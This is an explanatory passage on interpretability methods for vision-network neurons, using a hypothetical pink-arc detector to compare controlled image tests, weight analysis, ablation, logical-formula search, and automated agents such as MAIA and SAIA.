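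A drawn arc on an empty background also differs from anything in the training set. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) compared how the output neurons of four ImageNet classifiers responded to photographs and to computer-generated pictures of the same 50 classes. The generated pictures excited the neurons slightly more, but the responses overlapped heavily, which offers some reassurance about artificial images in general. However, those pictures were realistic, so the result may not apply to a lone arc. To check whether using drawn arcs affects the results, one can cut arcs out of real handwritten digits, recolour them and compare the neurons' responses to both kinds.

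### Adding the rest of the digit

The four groups show whether the neuron needs pink and an arc, but not whether it also needs the rest of a 5. Testing that requires a third factor. The table gives the expected responses of four idealised neurons.

| Image | Pink-arc detector | "Pink 5" detector | Pink detector | Detector of 5s in any colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pink 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
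| Green 5 | no | no | no | yes |
| Pink arc alone | yes | no | yes | no |
| Pink 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Pink 5 with the lower arc erased | no | no | yes | no |

No two columns are the same, so these five images are enough to distinguish the idealised neurons. Real neurons will often give partial responses. For example, a "pink 5" detector might respond at half strength to a 5 without its arc.

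Replacing the arc with a straight pink stroke of the same length is a better control than erasing it, because erasing it also removes ink and creates a new stroke end. Another test is to colour the arc green and leave the rest of the 5 pink. Like the earlier image of a pink line and a green arc, this would distinguish a pink-arc detector from a neuron that only needs pink and an arc somewhere in its receptive field. The permuted colours in Deephys could not distinguish the two, because every digit still had a single colour.

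### The curve detectors as a model

Researchers ran the most thorough tests of this kind in 2020, on ten neurons in the fifth layer of InceptionV1. Each neuron detects curves in a particular range of orientations, and together they cover most orientations.

The researchers first measured tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response against one property of the image. As the curve in an image rotated, each neuron's response peaked at its preferred orientation and fell on either side. They then drew artificial curves to vary orientation and curvature together. Some of these drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for the dataset, so an image does not have to look like a photograph to activate a neuron strongly. Tiny changes in a drawing sometimes changed the response a lot, which is another reason to average over many slightly different strokes.

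To check that the neurons detected curves and not just any line with the right orientation, the researchers also drew angles. They gradually rounded the corners until the angles became arcs, and the strongest response increased at each step. The same series would be useful for the pink-arc neuron, because a right-pointing angle is one of the most likely shapes it could be detecting instead of an arc.

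The researchers also tested colour and found that the neurons responded to curves largely regardless of it. Yet the optimised images of these neurons show bright, contrasting hues on the two sides of the curve, which the researchers attribute to a preference for a change of colour at the boundary. Someone who saw only the optimised images could easily conclude that the neurons need particular colours.

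One of the researchers sorted more than 800 dataset images by hand without seeing how strongly they excited a chosen neuron. The strongest responses came mainly from clear curves. Images that excited the neuron weakly were much more common and harder to classify. Clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the neuron's average activation. The researchers argue that labelling errors and noisy images explain much of the rest, but the neuron could also have a secondary function.

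To test whether a neuron combines colour and shape, one can measure its orientation tuning curve twice, once with pink arcs and once with light green ones. Suppose that pink arcs give responses of 10, 6 and 2 as they rotate away from the preferred orientation. If green arcs give the same responses, colour is irrelevant. If they give 6, 2 and 0, pink adds a constant 4, and ReLU has set the last green value to 0 instead of -2. If they give 5, 3 and 1, changing the colour halves the response, as one would expect if the effects of colour and shape multiply. If green arcs give 0 at every orientation, the neuron needs pink, and straight pink strokes can then show whether it also needs the arc.

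### What the weights add

The responses show what a neuron does for the images tested, and the weights can explain why. Each earlier neuron contributes its response multiplied by its weight. To trace a conjunction, an experimenter can proceed as follows:

1. Find the earlier neurons with large positive or negative weights into the chosen neuron.
2. Test each of them with the same colours and shapes, and sort them into colour neurons, curve neurons and others.
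3. For each test image, add up the contributions of each group.
4. Compare the total with the chosen neuron's threshold.

The table shows an invented result for a neuron with a threshold of 6.

| Image | Colour neurons | Curve neurons | Others | Total minus threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pink arc | 4 | 5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Straight pink stroke | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Light green arc | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
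| Straight light green stroke | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −5 |

The neuron responds only to the pink arc, so its conjunction index is 1. But the green arc is only 0.5 short of the threshold. A green arc that raised the curve neurons' contribution from 5 to 6 would excite the neuron without any pink. The experimenter can therefore use the weights to predict which image is most likely to show that the neuron doesn't need both properties, then draw that image and test it.

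If the curve neurons contributed much less for green arcs than for pink ones, some of them would already combine colour and shape, and the experimenter would have to look for the conjunction one layer earlier. Many networks also rescale each neuron's sum before ReLU, a step called batch normalisation. The experimenter must include this rescaling in the weights and the threshold before comparing them.

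*Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares a network's weights to a compiled program, which fully specifies what the program does but is hard to read. First-layer weights are easier to interpret because they apply directly to pixels. A weight of 0.8 in a later layer means little without knowing what the neuron at the other end detects, and if that neuron is polysemantic, sorting it into a single group will be misleading.

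The strongest check is to rebuild the mechanism. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, worked out from InceptionV1's weights how it detects curves, then set the weights of a new network by hand to do the same. Their artificial neurons responded much like the originals across a range of radii and orientations. One could similarly replace the pink-arc neuron with the sum of one colour signal and one curve signal, minus a threshold. If the replacement predicts the original's responses to digits and colours not used to design it, this would be much stronger evidence for the explanation than an index from four groups of images.

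### Removing the neuron

To ablate, or remove, a neuron, researchers fix its output at its inactive value and measure how the network's answers change. When researchers removed a detector of right-facing heads and necks from an image classifier, the classifier began to misclassify animals facing right. This is good evidence that the network used the neuron to classify those animals.

A test that removes the pink-arc neuron should measure accuracy separately for pink 5s, green 5s, pink 3s and so on. If removing it lowers the accuracy for pink 5s from 98% to 80% and leaves the rest unchanged, the network relies on the neuron to recognise pink 5s. But removing a plain pink detector could have the same effect, so the drop doesn't show that the neuron needs an arc.

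Ablation shows little about images to which the neuron doesn't respond. If its output for a green 5 is already 0, setting it to 0 changes nothing. The reverse test is more informative here: show the network a green 5, set the neuron to the value it has for a pink 5, and check whether the score for 5 rises. This shows how the network would use a signal that the neuron doesn't normally send for that image.

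If removal has no effect, the neuron may be unused, or other neurons may carry the same information. Removing the whole group of similar neurons can distinguish the two cases.

### Searching for a logical formula

The detailed study of ten curve detectors took months, so automated methods are attractive for networks with thousands of neurons. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes each neuron with a logical formula such as "pink AND arc". Mu and Andreas tested this on the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. They used images labelled with 1,105 concepts, such as colours, objects and parts of objects.

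They treat a neuron as active only at the 0.5% of image positions where its response is highest. They score a formula by its overlap with this activity. As in Network Dissection, the overlap is the number of positions where the formula is true and the neuron is active, divided by the number where at least one of these holds.

There are too many formulas with ten or more concepts to try them all, so Mu and Andreas use a beam search. It starts with the ten best single concepts, combines each with every other concept using AND, OR and NOT, keeps the ten best results and repeats until the formulas reach a chosen length.

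Allowing formulas with up to ten concepts raised the average overlap by 68%, from 0.059 to 0.099, but the best formulas still covered only about a tenth of the combined area on average. Mu and Andreas then examined 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% detected a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31% were polysemantic. One neuron had the single label "bullring", but its longer formula included baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds, and excluded football fields. The longer formula raised this neuron's overlap from 0.05 to 0.17.

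Of their examples, the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" comes closest to describing a neuron that combines colour with something else. It suggests that blue suppresses the neuron, but a correlation could produce the same formula. For example, the neuron might respond more strongly to rivers with visible banks, while most of the blue water in the dataset is open sea. Recolouring the same river in several photographs would test whether blue itself suppresses the neuron.

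A more basic problem is that the 0.5% cutoff can give an additive neuron the same score as a strict conjunction detector. For a pair such as pink and an arc, the additive neuron from the first section responds with 0 to neither, 1 to either alone and 2 to both. If pink arcs cover 0.5% of the image positions, they are exactly the positions that count as active, so both neurons get a perfect overlap of 1 with "pink AND arc". The cutoff creates the AND by treating the additive neuron's moderate responses to pink alone and to arcs alone as inactivity.

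Correlated data make matters worse. Suppose a dataset has 100 pink 5s, two pink 3s and no other pink digits. A neuron detects pink but misses the two 3s because they are faint. If we count whole images, "pink" has an overlap of 100/102, or 0.98, and "pink AND 5" has an overlap of 1, so the wrong formula scores higher. Without the two pink 3s, "pink", "5" and "pink AND 5" would all score 1.

The search can also miss a real conjunction. If neither "pink" nor "arc" is among the ten best single concepts, the search may never test their combination. Formulas are also limited to labelled concepts. One neuron in the study seemed to detect vertical rails, which had no label, so its formula listed cradles, buses and fire escapes. In a dataset with labels only for colours and digits, a pink-arc neuron might be given the formula "pink AND (3 OR 5)".

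### Agents that run experiments

A language model can instead design the experiments. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, a system that writes and runs short programs to investigate a neuron. It can look up the 15 dataset images that excite the neuron most, generate new images from text, edit images and measure the neuron's response. It could therefore turn a pink arc green and measure whether the response changes.

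Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial neurons to test MAIA on known behaviour. Some detected a single concept, some detected either of two concepts, and some detected one concept only when another was present, such as a dog only when there was also a leash. Human judges compared two proposed descriptions of a neuron with the true one and chose the better match. They preferred MAIA's description to that of MILAN, an older method that uses only dataset examples, in 73% of trials. They preferred MAIA's description to that of human experts with the same tools in 53% of trials.

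These percentages combine all three types of neuron, so they don't show how often MAIA detected that a neuron needed two things. The other evaluation, which also covered real neurons, has a similar weakness because it compared responses to images that fit a description with responses to unrelated images. For "intricate masks", the unrelated images included a red bus and a field of flowers. For "pink arc", this method would compare the "both" group with the "neither" group, so an additive neuron would pass as easily as a conjunction detector.

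MAIA was better than a standard statistical method at finding neurons that do not depend on a misleading background. In the training data, each of four dog breeds usually appeared with its own type of background, much as each digit may have its own colour. A classifier that used all 512 neurons in the last layer was right 73.1% of the time when the backgrounds changed. With only the 22 neurons that MAIA selected as reliable, it was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 75.7% for 22 neurons chosen by the statistical method. So an agent's experiments can help separate properties that usually occur together, though MAIA needed human supervision. It sometimes drew conclusions from too few images or favoured its first idea, and the image editor did not always make the requested change.

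In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) added a step in which the agent tests its own conclusion. The agent, SAIA, generates some images that should score high and others that should score low. If the results don't fit, it revises its explanation, for up to ten rounds. The researchers tested it on 130 artificial classifiers that each relied on an extra property. Some combined an object with a colour, such as a bus detector that responded less to buses that weren't red.

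The researchers also built ten classifiers that each depended on two properties besides the object. Five required both, for example a wooden bench on a beach, and five accepted either. When both were required, SAIA found both properties in 80% of cases and MAIA in none. The researchers attribute this to SAIA's choice of low-scoring images, some of which had only one of the two properties, like the "colour only" and "shape only" groups of the two-by-two test. When either property was enough, SAIA found both only 20% of the time, probably because it stopped once it had found one. Five classifiers of each kind is a very small sample, but the difference between SAIA and MAIA fits the argument that images with only one of the properties are essential.

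SAIA would still have difficulty with a neuron that detects a pink arc. When it tests a single property, it keeps the object in every generated image, so it would compare pink arcs with green arcs and might never test a straight pink stroke. Its image generator is also better suited to objects such as benches than to an arc of exact curvature, colour and thickness. An agent that can write programs could draw the strokes directly, which would be more accurate and take less computation. SAIA also did worse when a classifier relied on an unexpected feature, so a model biased towards digits might too readily interpret the arc as a 5.

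### Checking explanations after the fact

Other recent methods generate an explanation first and then check it. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, do this in three steps:

1. Select neurons whose strongest responses stand out from their usual ones, and take the 20 images that excite each of them most.
2. Group similar images together and use CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to propose two concepts for each group.
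3. Generate new images of each concept and measure how often they activate the neuron.

For one neuron, images of a "curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 0.98. Images of another proposed concept had a rate of only 0.26, which suggested that this concept was wrong. On ResNet-50, the average activation rate was about 86%, compared with 58% for the best older method.

A rate of 100% for "pink arc" would show that pink arcs are enough to activate the neuron, but not that both properties are needed, because a neuron that detects only pink would also score 100%. Images of "pink" and of "arc" could provide a comparison, but an additive neuron may respond too weakly to either one to count as active. The method would then reject both concepts, as it would for a conjunction detector. The first step also selects neurons by comparing their 99th percentile response with their median. If fewer than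 1% of the images contain pink arcs, both values can be zero for a strict conjunction detector, and the method may discard it before testing it.

Kopf and colleagues score an explanation by comparing a neuron's responses to generated images with its responses to varied photographs. One of their scores is the probability that a generated image excites the neuron more than a photograph does. Even with green arcs in place of the photographs, this score would not distinguish a conjunction detector from an additive neuron, because a pink arc excites both more than a green arc does. Telling them apart requires comparing the sizes of the responses as well as their order. Kopf and colleagues also found that explanations tend to be less accurate for lower layers, where one would expect to find detectors of simple shape fragments.

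Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, argue that an explanation should fit a neuron's responses to all images, not only its strongest responses. They measure how well the neuron's response correlates with people's judgements of whether the described concept is present. Choosing the most informative images for people to label cut the number of labels by a factor of about 30, and a statistical method for combining several people's answers cut it by a further factor of about five. Combining answers matters because people were wrong about 13% of the time. If only 10 of 1,000 images contain a pink arc, that error rate would produce about 129 false reports of a pink arc and 9 correct ones.

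In a comparison of existing methods, weighted sums such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat" gave the best explanations. A sum naturally describes an additive neuron, but a conjunction detector needs an AND. Correlation can in principle show which description fits better, but only if the dataset contains enough images with only one of the properties. The calculation below is for the additive neuron with responses of 0, 1, 1 and 2, incorrectly described as "pink AND arc".

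| Images with neither, colour only, shape only, both | Correlation with "pink AND arc" |
|---|---|
| 250, 250, 250, 250 | 0.82 |
| 900, 1, 1, 98 | 0.997 |

The correct description, "pink + arc", has a correlation of 1 in both datasets. In the second dataset, the wrong description's correlation is almost as high, and ordinary labelling errors would easily hide the difference. Adding a few hundred drawn images of green arcs and straight pink strokes would reveal the difference better than labelling thousands more pink 5s.

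Another proposal, from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), is to evaluate descriptions without human judgement by testing whether components of a model are functionally interchangeable. If two neurons are both labelled "pink arc", a researcher could swap their outputs, adjust for scale and check whether the network behaves as before. On a dataset in which every 5 is pink, an additive neuron might replace a conjunction detector without changing any answers. A green 5 would be a better test because it excites only the additive neuron.
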